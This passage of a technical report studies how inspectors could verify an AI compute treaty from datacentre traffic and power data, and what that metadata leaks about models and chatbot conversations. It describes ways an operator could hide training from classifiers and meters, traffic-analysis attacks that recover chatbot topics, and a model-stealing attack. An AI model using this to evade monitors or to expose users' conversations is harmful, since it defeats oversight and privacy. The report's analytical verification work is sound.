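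Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to evade their own classifier. They slowed training down, mixed it with inference and made it resemble cryptocurrency mining. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the previous classifier and ran training only while that copy didn't flag it. Up to 94 percent of the activity evaded the old version. After retraining on the other attacks, the new version detected between 43 and 87 percent of activity that used an attack of this kind left out of its training data. LoRA fine-tuning diluted with other work was the hardest to detect. When the evader tried to hide training spread over several accelerators, the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of the activity, even when its training data didn't include the method.

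That last result is encouraging for a treaty, since the runs a treaty aims to stop use many accelerators. But Rahman and Tajdari never tested more than eight accelerators in a single server. The classifier also raises false alarms in about 3 percent of 30-second periods. At a site with 100,000 accelerators and no training, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 at any moment. Averaging over hours should remove most of these errors, unless some legitimate workload consistently resembles training.

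Chip readings and network fields complement each other. Chip readings can reveal training inside a single server, which does not appear in network records. But each chip's readings cover only that chip, so they can't distinguish a thousand small, permitted fine-tuning jobs from one banned run on the same accelerators. Flow records can, because they show which servers exchange data. Ansari cites classifiers that combined power, network bandwidth and chip activity to identify training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs.

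Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't falsify the readings, but ensuring this would require special hardware. A power meter on the building's supply cable avoids this problem because the inspector can own it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for the same rhythm in power use that shows up in network traffic. Power rises while the accelerators compute and falls while they exchange gradients, a cycle that repeats about once a second in the paper's model. The rhythm drifts when machines slow down or heat up, so the researchers use a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

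When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work per step to an extreme degree, hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small tests, the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to train the model equally well with this disguise.

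All the power data came from a simulation, so these figures need confirmation at a real site. Kimpson and colleagues also note that their method detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it. Inspectors who look for a rhythm in flow records would have the same problem with, for example, a weather simulation whose machines exchange results after every time step. Inference should rarely show a steady rhythm, because a service keeps adding new requests and dropping finished ones.

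The power meter has to take at least two readings a second. This suggests that flow records covering up to one second each would be too coarse to show the fastest training steps, although the six-second steps of a model like Llama 3.1 405B would be easy to see. The meter would also give the inspector an independent check on the host's flow records. If it showed a steady training rhythm but the records had no matching bursts, the host would have to explain the difference.

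### Does the job match its declaration?

If the host declares how it has split up a job, the inspector can predict much of the traffic. In the job with 512 accelerators, each of the eight copies of the model has eight pipeline stages, with eight accelerators per stage. An accelerator in a middle stage should exchange data over the network with nine others: its seven counterparts in the other copies and its two neighbors in the stages before and after. Liu and colleagues find the same number in practice, out of the 64 accelerators it could plausibly contact. A tenth partner would be easy to spot in the flow records and would need an explanation.

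The inspector can check other parts of a declaration in the same way. The records show when the job started and stopped, how long each step took and how many bytes moved in each step. The byte count should fit the declared model size. For these checks, declarations would have to be more detailed than developers' usual descriptions of their training runs. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic from training, notes that published accounts often leave out details that affect communication.

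The number of jobs could be a bigger practical problem than the matching itself. Alibaba's training cloud has handled about five million jobs in just over three years, or more than 4,000 a day. About half of the containers, the software packages these jobs run in, last less than an hour. Inspectors couldn't discuss each job with the host, so software would have to do the matching and refer only large or unmatched jobs to them.

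Very small jobs could be exempt, since eight H100s can do at most 0.3 percent of 10²² FLOP in one hour. The software would still have to add up jobs that might belong together, because a host can save a half-trained model and continue training it in a new job. Flow records alone may not reveal the connection if the new job runs on different machines.

An inspector who finds a mismatch can seek an explanation before making an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector with ambiguous evidence first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely. If this doesn't settle the matter, the inspector could demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. Traffic records are well suited to the first stages because they let the inspector ask specific questions, such as why machine 4,071 exchanged data with a job it didn't belong to.

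A match between the disclosed fields and the declared workload proves much less than a mismatch, because a forbidden model of the same size and schedule would match too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures the traffic itself for later verification of what ran.

### How much computation did the job use?

None of the network fields counts arithmetic operations. Flow records do give an upper limit on the total, which is the number of accelerators in the job multiplied by its running time and each chip's peak speed. The true figure can be far lower. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the 2025 draft agreement, about 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, those chips could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours.

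The real run took longer to reach 10²⁴ operations. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. With 405 billion parameters and 16 million tokens per step, each step needed about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the run passed 10²⁴ after about 25,700 steps, or 44 hours. An inspector who relied on the upper limit would have challenged the host more than a day too early.

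The upper limit can also be too low if the inspector assumes the wrong number format. An H100 computes about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which the draft's figures appear to be based on. Headers don't show which format the chips use for their arithmetic, and the transmitted data may be in a different format. To be safe, the inspector would have to assume the faster speed, which would cut the 17 hours to less than nine and lead to even more false suspicions.

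Pipeline traffic could narrow the estimate. In the Llama run, one group of 128 accelerators processed 131,072 tokens per step. At 32,768 bytes per token, each pipeline stage should have sent about 4.3 gigabytes to the next in the forward pass. If a host declared this many tokens but the flow records showed 8.6 gigabytes, the job may have processed twice as many tokens and so used twice as much computation. This calculation needs the host's declared number of values per token and their format, so it can check the host's declarations for consistency but can't measure computation independently.

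An electricity meter could provide a separate estimate. Ansari notes that inspectors can convert energy use into an approximate number of operations. Accelerators draw less power while they wait for data, so energy use should track the amount of work more closely than running time does. The result would still depend on the type of chip and the number format, but a host that claimed its 16,000 accelerators had been mostly idle would have a hard time explaining a meter reading typical of a full workload.

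## What would the same fields reveal about the host's models and customers?

An inspector can check a declared training job by predicting its traffic from the model's size and layout. Conversely, someone who has the traffic records but no declaration can estimate much of what the host would have declared. Traffic to and from customers reveals different secrets, some of them even when the records are very coarse.

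### From bytes back to the model

*The Life of a Token* provides formulas for calculating a training job's traffic from the design of the model. In data parallelism, each copy of the model, or replica, computes one gradient value for every parameter. With P parameters and s bytes per value, a full set of gradients takes up P × s bytes. To combine their gradients, the replicas often use a ring all-reduce, in which N replicas form a ring and cut their gradients into N equal chunks:

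1. Each replica sends a chunk to its neighbor, which adds its own values and passes the sum on in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each replica holds one chunk with the total for all replicas.
2. The finished chunks travel around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every replica has all of them.

Each replica therefore sends 2(N − 1) chunks, each 1/N of the full set, and the number of bytes it sends per training step is

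B = 2 × (N − 1)/N × P × s

The tutorial only calculates traffic from the model, but its equation is easy to solve for P. Suppose the records show eight replicas that each send 245 gigabytes per step. With eight replicas, the equation multiplies P × s by 1.75, so a full set of gradients takes up 140 gigabytes. At 2 bytes per value, the model has 70 billion parameters. If each replica is spread over 64 accelerators, each accelerator sends only about 3.8 gigabytes, so the inspector must first add up the traffic from all 64. Grouping methods such as LLMPrism's can show which accelerators belong together and where each step ends.

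A small experiment in the tutorial allows a rough check. The researchers trained a model with about 128 million parameters on up to seven machines, each with one accelerator and a 10-gigabit link. Exchanging the gradients took 170 milliseconds with two machines, 250 with four and 340 with seven. If the links ran at full speed and carried 2-byte values, the reverse calculation gives 106, 104 and 124 million parameters. All three are within 20 percent of the true number, even though the byte counts had to be inferred from the timing. Flow records would provide them directly. However, a large cluster has far more than seven machines, and there seems to be no published test at that scale.

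Pipeline traffic reveals something about the model's shape. When one stage passes a small batch of text to the next, the message takes up

b × T × d × s

bytes, where b is the number of sequences in the batch, T is the number of tokens in each, and d is the hidden width, the number of values that represent each token between layers. If a message of about 134 megabytes carries 8,192 tokens at 2 bytes per value, the width is 8,192.

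The message size gives only the product of the number of tokens and the width, and an outsider wouldn't necessarily know the number of tokens. The same 134 megabytes could carry 16,384 tokens at a width of 4,096, or 4,096 tokens at a width of 16,384. The parameter count helps to identify the width. As a rule of thumb, each layer of a standard language model has about 12 × d² parameters, where d is the width. A model with 70 billion parameters would then have about 87 layers at a width of 8,192, 348 at 4,096, or 22 at 16,384. The models listed in the tutorial have between 12 and 105 layers, so 348 is very unlikely, and 22 would be unusually few for a model of this size. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

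Estimating the model's width takes more detailed records than estimating its parameter count. The parameter estimate relies on the total bytes sent per step, which one-second flow records would show well enough if a step lasts several seconds. A 134-megabyte pipeline message crosses a 400-gigabit link in under 3 milliseconds, so a one-second record would combine many messages. An observer would then know the total pipeline traffic per step but would need the number of tokens to work out the width. Header samples could show where each message begins and ends.

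Traffic from tensor parallelism could reveal the number of layers more directly. Each layer typically requires four exchanges per batch, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so an observer could count the exchanges in a batch and divide by four. But operators usually keep this traffic inside a server or rack, where the network records don't cover it.

### How reliable are these estimates?

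The calculation assumes 2-byte values and plain data parallelism, in which each replica keeps a full copy of the model. Many developers use sharding instead, which means that the accelerators divide the training data structures among themselves to save memory. Lighter forms of sharding leave the traffic volume roughly unchanged. Full sharding, which also divides up the parameters, increases it by about half because the accelerators have to collect the missing parameters before each forward and backward pass. The same 245 gigabytes can therefore point to several model sizes:

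| Training method, with eight replicas | 1-byte values | 2-byte values | 4-byte values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or lightly sharded | 140 billion parameters | 70 billion | 35 billion |
| Fully sharded | 93 billion | 47 billion | 23 billion |

Gradient compression would distort the estimate much more. If the host used the 117-fold compression that Scher and Thiergart describe, each replica would send only 2.1 gigabytes, and the model would appear to have 600 million parameters.

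Even a correct parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation a mixture-of-experts model uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. An inspector who estimated its training computation from the full count would overestimate it about 18-fold.

Routing tokens to experts and back also adds traffic. In one of the tutorial's examples, eight accelerators each start with a 50-megabyte block of activations and send every token to one expert. Each accelerator then sends about 44 megabytes per exchange, or 175 megabytes per layer over the forward and backward passes. With two experts per token, the volume would double. The extra traffic could therefore reveal how many experts the model uses for each token.

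An observer can't always tell kinds of traffic apart by message size. In the tutorial's example of a combined schedule, tensor and pipeline parallelism both produce messages of about 50 megabytes. Flow records can separate traffic by destination, since pipeline partners are usually different machines from gradient partners. The host might also replace the ring with a tree, in which some replicas send more than others. The total for all replicas stays the same, so it is safer to use than one replica's share. Some methods also do part of the adding inside each server, so that part doesn't appear in the network records.

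A host would be unwise to rely on this uncertainty, because only a few settings are common and the timing of the traffic can rule some of them out. Full sharding, for example, produces traffic before the forward pass and again before the backward pass, while plain data parallelism exchanges gradients once per update. An inspector checking a declaration would face the same uncertainty and would probably ask the host to declare its number format and sharding method, which would remove most of the host's protection.

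### A compute limit depends on the secret figures

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total computation is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches the 2025 draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens. To establish when a model reaches the limit, an inspector would want P and D, but developers often keep both secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety.

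The traffic could supply both figures. Suppose each of the eight replicas sends 64 messages of 134 megabytes per step from one pipeline stage to the next in the forward pass. At 8,192 tokens per message, the job processes about 4.2 million tokens per step and reaches the limit after some 568,000 steps. An inspector who can do this calculation also learns the batch size, the amount of training data and the ratio of data to parameters, here 34 tokens per parameter. A competitor could estimate from these figures what the model cost to train and how its developer divides a budget between model size and data.

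The limit depends only on the product of P and D, so the inspector doesn't need to know how the host divided the computation between a larger model and more data. The conflict arises because the most direct evidence for the product is the separate values of P and D. An aggregate figure or a proof that disclosed only the product would reveal less, but the inspector would need some other reason to believe it.

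Companies have tried to keep even a model's hidden width secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) worked out the widths of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries. A language model's last step converts a list of d values, where d is the hidden width, into a score for every entry in its vocabulary. No more than d of these lists of scores can be linearly independent, so the researchers collected more than d lists and counted the independent ones to find the width. They published the widths of two older models, 1,024 and 2,048, but withheld that of GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to the attack.

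A model's width alone is probably worth little to a competitor today, since many developers of open models publish it. Token counts, batch sizes and how a model uses its experts are more useful because they reflect expensive experiments. The host's loss also depends on what else the agreement requires it to disclose. The 2025 draft would already give the treaty body all the training code for supervised runs, so traffic records would add little. They would matter more at sites where the host had agreed to disclose only metadata.

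### What packet sizes reveal about conversations

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token, or a few at a time, as soon as the model produces it. Ordinary web encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece of text, so an encrypted packet's size reveals the length of the text inside. The gaps between packets show how quickly the model produced the text.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used packet sizes and times to recognize the topic of a conversation. With a language model's help, they wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercially available models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and added random spaces to the questions so that providers would not return stored answers. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and times, and tested them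 on versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier could find a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without any false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected that it would still make none if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic, but they had too little data to test this. At that ratio, for even half of its alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than one in 50,000 unrelated conversations, and the researchers had fewer than 12,000 of these for each model. However, the attack on one model kept improving as they collected more data, and a government could collect far more than they did.

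An attacker may be able to recover more than the topic. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reconstructed both questions and answers in medical and legal applications. The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and builds a database of conversations with the matching traffic. After intercepting someone else's encrypted conversation, the attacker searches the database for similar traffic. A language model then writes text that would produce the observed pattern, and revises its guess several times. On average, the method recovered about 70 percent of the information in each conversation. An inspecting state could build such a database for any service open to the public.

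*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) makes it possible to compare packet-level data with simple totals. The researchers sent 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times, producing 60,000 conversations. The prompts covered six categories, such as summarizing, writing code and mathematics. The researchers downloaded and ran open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over fully to large commercial services.

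| What the observer wants to know | Accuracy with packet sizes and times | Accuracy with totals only | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models answered | 95.7% | 30.2% | 10% |
| Which of 6 categories the prompt belonged to | 67.4% | 37.1% | 16.7% |

The figures for prompt categories use only the traffic from the model to the user. The paper's abstract gives higher overall results, 97.7 percent for models and 76.7 percent for categories. The most revealing features were bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in the same direction. Bursts alone were enough to identify the model 94.2 percent of the time.

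Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the traffic between a model and groups of AI agents that worked together on tasks such as bargaining, fixing software bugs and analyzing contracts. A classifier used this traffic to identify which of 10 types of task a group was working on. It was right about 86 percent of the time, and 66.5 to 78 percent of the time when it had traffic from only one agent. A company that uses agents for legal or product-development work might therefore reveal what it is working on, even if it hides some of its connections.

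Packet-level header samples could identify a served model from a list of candidates, which might help an inspector check the host's declaration. But the benchmark's classifier always picks one of the models it knows, so it can't recognize a secret model that isn't on the list.

### Which of these leaks would remain in a flow summary?

The strongest attacks need the size and time of each packet, and the cleartext-header design would supply both. Encrypting more of the packet wouldn't hide its length on external links, because internet routers need to read the header that contains it. A flow summary should be much safer because it leaves out the sizes and times of individual packets.

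One-second summaries of traffic would still leak some information. In the benchmark, the typical gap between response packets was about 19 to 52 milliseconds, so a one-second record would combine roughly 20 to 50 packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested a model that grouped its output similarly, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time. The attack's score for recognizing the topic was about 84 percent, where 100 is perfect and guessing would give about 50. But if one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic, more than 99 percent of the attack's alarms would be false. One-second records would therefore probably be of little use for finding rare conversations, though they might help confirm a suspicion about a particular customer.

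Totals can be sensitive too. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier research that inferred a translation's target language from the number of tokens in the answer, which an observer can estimate from the response time. A flow record of that response would include its duration and size.

Internal traffic might reveal prompt lengths, because the KV cache that one server sends to another grows with every token. For Llama 3.1 405B at 2 bytes per value, the cache is about 516 kilobytes per token, so a 10,000-token prompt would require sending about 5.2 gigabytes. In the benchmark, traffic from the user to the model, which mainly showed the prompt's length, was enough to identify the prompt's category 51.7 percent of the time. Prompt lengths would be harder to infer on a busy service, because one record could cover many customers' prompts.

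Providers can reduce the leak without the inspector's help. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses against attacks on two versions of GPT-4o mini, using the same 100-point measure:

| Defense | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending five tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models they tried. The researchers think that random-length text probably makes the attack impractical for now, but that better attacks could change this.

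OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Other providers declined or didn't reply. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defenses in only one.

Changing the prompt or the model's settings also makes the model somewhat harder to identify. Pouryousef and colleagues wrapped each prompt in extra instructions, which cut the accuracy of model identification from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. Varying the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, cut it to between 75 and 88.8 percent. A host that cares about its customers' privacy should probably use several defenses at once, since the signals overlap and hiding one leaves the others.

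### Business secrets in the totals

Coarse records protect conversations fairly well, but they protect the operator's business secrets much less, because daily or even weekly totals can show how a company is doing. No study seems to have measured how accurately an outsider could infer this, but some of the inferences are straightforward.

Port counters show which machines are busy. If a third of a cloud company's accelerators send almost nothing for a month, its customers could demand lower prices, and its competitors could guess that it had bought too many chips. The counters would miss jobs that stay within one server, but a competitor might still find them useful.

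The same fields would also show when a large training run ends and when the finished model is copied to other servers. Each server that loads a 70-billion-parameter model receives 140 gigabytes. If thousands of servers receive that amount within a few days of the end of a long run, the company is probably about to launch a new model. A competitor could bring forward its own announcement, and an investor could trade on the information.

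Failed runs also show up in the metadata, as when a job stops, loads an earlier saved version and restarts, or disappears after weeks of training. An inspector with flow records like those LLMPrism uses could find out how often the host's machines delay its work. Smaller jobs might reveal research plans, since a series of runs that each use twice as many accelerators as the last looks like preparation for a much larger model.

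Outgoing traffic gives a rough measure of sales. At Cankaya's estimate of 250 bytes per token, a service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day produces about 4 billion tokens, which would bring in 40,000 dollars at an assumed price of 10 dollars per million tokens. If the records include outside addresses, they may also show which companies are customers and how much each uses. Replacing every address with "outside", as in the illustrative schedule, would hide who the customers are but leave total traffic visible.

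Once the records leave the country, the host can't check whether any of this reaches competitors in the inspecting state.

### The risk of keeping encrypted payloads

An inspector with equipment on the links could store the encrypted payloads along with the headers, in case the host later needs to decrypt a sample to show that it complied. The host would then have to rely on its encryption for as long as the content stayed sensitive. An old model's weights lose much of their value when better models appear, but a customer's medical history or a government's plans can stay sensitive for decades.

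Many systems set up the shared AES-GCM key through a separate exchange based on public-key cryptography. If the inspector records that exchange, an attacker who can later break it could recover the key and read everything the key protected, without breaking AES-GCM itself. A host can reduce this risk by setting up keys with post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers, or by distributing them over a link that the inspector doesn't record.

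In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies said the weaknesses were mathematical, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They didn't name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether AI clusters use any of them. They also didn't discuss recorded traffic.

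Other recent warnings apply more directly to stored data. Three days before the statement, the NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites the agency as saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat but that researchers expect attacks to improve. A treaty that let foreign inspectors keep ciphertext would give them material that intelligence services otherwise have to intercept.

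The volume of data gives the host only limited protection. At full load, 100,000 NICs each running at 400 gigabits per second would send 5 petabytes every second, far more than anyone could keep, but an inspector could choose what to store. The complete weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fit on an ordinary portable drive, and the readable headers would help the inspector find when a server loads them.

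A tap that replaces each payload with a hash, as Cankaya proposes, avoids most of this risk, provided the host can verify that the tap discards the original. If the inspector needs some ciphertext for later challenges, that ciphertext could stay at the host's site in storage that both sides have sealed, and be destroyed on a fixed date.

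## How far can the records be blurred or hidden and still serve the inspector?

A host can make its traffic records less revealing before the inspector receives them, as network operators do with flow records they share with researchers. *IP Flow Anonymization Support* (Boschi and Trammell, 2011) lists the usual methods, including coarser times, rounded byte counts, random noise, and pseudonyms in place of addresses. Operators use these methods mainly to hide who contacted whom. An inspector needs much of that information about the machines inside a data center, so a treaty clause can't simply copy the list.

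### One training run at three levels of detail

Suppose the site with 100,000 NICs has 1,000 racks of 100 NICs each, with one accelerator per NIC. The host trains a model with 70 billion parameters on eight racks. Each of these racks holds one copy of the model, spread over 64 of its accelerators, and the copies pass their gradients around a ring. Each step takes ten seconds and processes about 4.2 million tokens. During a step, every rack sends 245 gigabytes to the next rack in the ring. The run reaches the 2025 draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 66 days.

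| | Every flow, in one-second records | Totals per pair of racks per hour | One bit per rack per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the whole site per day | 55 terabytes | 192 megabytes | 125 bytes |
| What the run looks like | 512 NICs with a burst every ten seconds | Eight racks in a ring, each sending the next 88 terabytes an hour | Eight racks above the threshold for 66 days |
| Which racks worked together? | Visible | Visible | Not visible |
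| Accelerators in the run | 512 | At most 800 | At most 800 |
| Earliest the run could have reached the limit, at H100 speed | 23 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Size of the model | About 70 billion parameters, if the inspector knows the number format and sharding method | Unknown without the step time | Unknown |

The hourly totals hide the model's width, because pipeline traffic stays inside each rack in this example and the records no longer contain the messages that could reveal it. They also hide the length of a step, which the inspector needs to work out the model's size. Each rack sends 3.5 bytes per parameter at every step, according to the ring formula in *The Life of a Token*, so 88 terabytes an hour means that the number of parameters times the number of steps is about 25 trillion. That fits a model with 70 billion parameters and 360 steps an hour, or one with 7 billion parameters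 and 3,600 steps.

An inspector can use this product to enforce a compute limit. Multiplying it by the number of tokens per step and by the usual six operations per parameter per token gives the run's computation. With 4.2 million tokens per step, the run uses about 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP an hour and reaches the limit after 66 days. The host would have to disclose its batch size but could keep the model's size secret. The result is reliable only if the host's declaration is accurate, since the host could understate the batch size or compress its gradients.

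Suppose each rack reports one bit a day, indicating whether it sent more than 200 terabytes to other racks. Each rack in the training run sends about 2,100 terabytes a day, while an inference service that splits Llama 3.1 405B between two groups of machines might send 110. The site reveals at most 1,000 bits of information a day, and in practice much less, because the same eight racks report the same value for weeks.

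The inspector can still use these bits to put a ceiling on the size of any run that produced heavy traffic. If only eight racks exceed the threshold, and they do so for less than two weeks, their heavy traffic can't have come from a run that reached the limit. But a host that exchanged gradients every 11 steps would stay below the 200-terabyte threshold, and the DiLoCo experiment exchanged them only every 500 steps. A threshold low enough to catch such infrequent exchanges would also flag the inference service. A site this large could reach the limit within hours, so a daily bit would come too late.

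### Coarser times and places

Removing fine timing protects conversations, but it also hides the rhythm of training and destroys the timeline that *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs from the gaps between flows. Inspectors can more reliably find which machines belong together, because the paper's method for that requires only a record of which accelerators exchanged data. However, an hourly total can merge separate jobs that used the same racks one after another, which would happen often on a cloud where half the containers last less than an hour.

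Reporting by rack instead of by NIC has a similar drawback, because two small jobs that share a rack may look like one larger job. But it can keep much more secret. In tests reported in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tensor parallelism produced more than 99 percent of the traffic. If all of that traffic stays inside racks, records of traffic between racks omit it.

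The Tor network has tried coarser reporting as a defense against a real attack. Tor hides who is visiting which website by sending traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. These relays used to publish their traffic totals for every four hours. An attacker could repeatedly download a large file from a hidden service and look for a relay whose traffic had jumped. teor (2017), in *Reporting Relay Bandwidth Less Often*, proposed 24-hour totals, so an attacker would need more traffic to cause a visible jump and more time to be sure of the result. Goulet (2017), in *Change bandwidth stats interval to 24 hours*, made the change that November. The change slowed the attack but did not rule it out, and it made the public graphs less detailed.

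An inspecting state could do much the same to a public chatbot by sending it a flood of long prompts and seeing which racks became busier. Boschi and Trammell call this traffic injection and note that it works fairly well even when timestamps are blurred.

An inspector who knows how the traffic normally behaves can also recover lost detail. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) describes models that estimate traffic for every millisecond from measurements 50 milliseconds apart. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026) describes ordinary cloud traffic as random at short time scales and training traffic as predictable even there, so training traffic should be easier to reconstruct. Li and colleagues calculated the traffic between each pair of accelerators from the model's design and the way the job was split, without running the job, and their results closely matched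 measurements. An inspector could calculate the hourly totals for many plausible designs and keep those that fit. A building's power meter might supply the missing step time. If it showed a ten-second cycle, the inspector could again infer 70 billion parameters from the 88 terabytes.

Totals can reveal the individual records behind them, as phone location data show. Phone companies have published how many users each cell tower served at a given time, believing that such counts protect individuals. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) describes an attack that recovered individual users' paths from these counts with 73 to 91 percent accuracy. It needed no prior knowledge of the users, because people's movements are regular and distinctive. D'Silva (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack and improved its accuracy by up to 16 percent. Nobody seems to have tried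 this on data center traffic, but training jobs are at least as regular as people's movements, so a similar attack might work there.

### Rounding and noise

If the host reported only that each rack sent between 128 and 256 gigabytes per step, the inspector could place the model between 37 and 73 billion parameters. The bands have to be wide to resist this kind of analysis. A reviewer for the IETF (2010), the internet standards body, warned that resisting it takes wider bands or stronger noise than many implementors would expect.

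Rounding also removes evidence that the inspector needs. If it makes all flow sizes equal, LLMPrism will misclassify gradient exchanges as pipeline traffic. Wide bands can hide large discrepancies between two devices' counts, so the two sides would have to compare exact counts inside the site before rounding them.

A second report can undo the rounding. If the host also disclosed an hourly total of 88 terabytes and the inspector knew that an hour contained 360 steps, the inspector could divide to get 244 gigabytes per step. Treaty drafters who blur one field therefore have to check what the other fields reveal about it.

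An inspector can average out random noise over many reports. Suppose the host adds an independent error of about 10 percent to each hourly total. Over 66 days the inspector receives 1,577 totals, and their average is off by only about 0.25 percent. *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (2026) notes that the traffic pattern of a training or inference job persists for as long as the job runs, from hours to weeks, so the reports on a job measure nearly the same thing. The host could instead add the same error to every report on a job, but then the inspector could use a single outside measurement to find the error and correct all of them.

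Differential privacy limits how much repeated queries can reveal in total. It adds enough noise that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by no more than a set factor, and each answer uses up part of a fixed allowance. *DPMon* (2025) applies this method to queries over flow records. The method could protect a chatbot's customers, since each contributes little to the total. It suits training runs badly because one run can produce nearly all the traffic of its racks, so noise that hid the run would also hide a violation.

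### Delayed release

Delaying the records can help protect secrets that become less sensitive with time. A company preparing to launch a model, for example, has less to fear if the inspector receives the records three months later. The host could publish a hash of each batch immediately, so that it couldn't rewrite the records unnoticed during the delay.

Delaying the records would still let the inspector draw all the usual conclusions, but perhaps too late to act on them. During a 90-day delay, the host could finish training a banned model and copy it elsewhere. Delay therefore suits detailed flow records better than port counters. The inspector could receive the counter readings every hour, and an unexplained reading could entitle them to the matching flow records at once.

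### Pseudonyms

Pseudonyms would hide which rack trains a company's new model and which customers use which machines. A foreign intelligence service trying to copy or sabotage a model would want to know where it is.

Pseudonyms leave much of the evidence intact. LLMPrism could still link records from the same machine, but it also needs data on which accelerators share a server, and unrelated pseudonyms for every NIC would hide that. The host could instead use pseudonyms that preserve the structure of the network, so that addresses that share a prefix get pseudonyms that share one too. Boschi and Trammell warn that attackers can exploit this structure. They also advise against making pseudonyms with a plain hash. An inspector with a list of the site's 100,000 addresses could hash them all in well under a second and match the results to the pseudonyms.

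Spot checks can reveal pseudonyms even when they are protected by a secret key. If the inspector orders test traffic of a known size between two machines, the matching flow record reveals both machines' pseudonyms. A permanent pseudonym would then stay exposed. Changing pseudonyms daily would limit the exposure but make it harder to add up a job's computation over several weeks. A large run would probably remain recognizable, since eight racks exchanging 88 terabytes an hour in a ring would stand out even under new pseudonyms. Daily changes would therefore mostly protect small jobs, including pieces of a banned run that the host had split up.

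*Polymorphic Encryption and Pseudonymisation of IP Network Flows* (Westerbaan and Hendriks, 2019) describes how to share control of the pseudonyms among five independent servers. The measuring device encrypts each address and sends it to the servers. Any three of them can turn it into a pseudonym for a particular recipient without revealing the address to any server. Each recipient gets a different set of pseudonyms, and an investigator needs a warrant to unmask one.

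Under a treaty, the host and the inspector could each run two of the five servers, and a neutral country could run the fifth. Neither side could unmask a machine alone, but either could do so with the neutral country's help. Westerbaan and Hendriks also mention giving one server a key share of its own, so that the system can't work without that server. This would give the host a veto, which is hard to reconcile with inspection. They also note that a flow's size and duration can reveal its content, such as which video someone watched, even when the addresses are hidden.

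### Padding to a constant rate

Pouryousef and colleagues found that packet sizes and bursts reveal a lot about chatbot conversations. The most thorough defense is to send the same amount of traffic all the time, filling the gaps with dummy packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes something close to this for the edge of a data center, though its purpose is to keep the host from smuggling out data. Its gateway stores packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a 10-millisecond schedule on a 100-gigabit link, a host could still hide about 19 bits in the number of packets it sent in each interval, and much more in their order. The paper therefore proposes fixing the order of the connections and the number of packets each one sends per interval. Information would then leak mainly through the opening and closing of connections.

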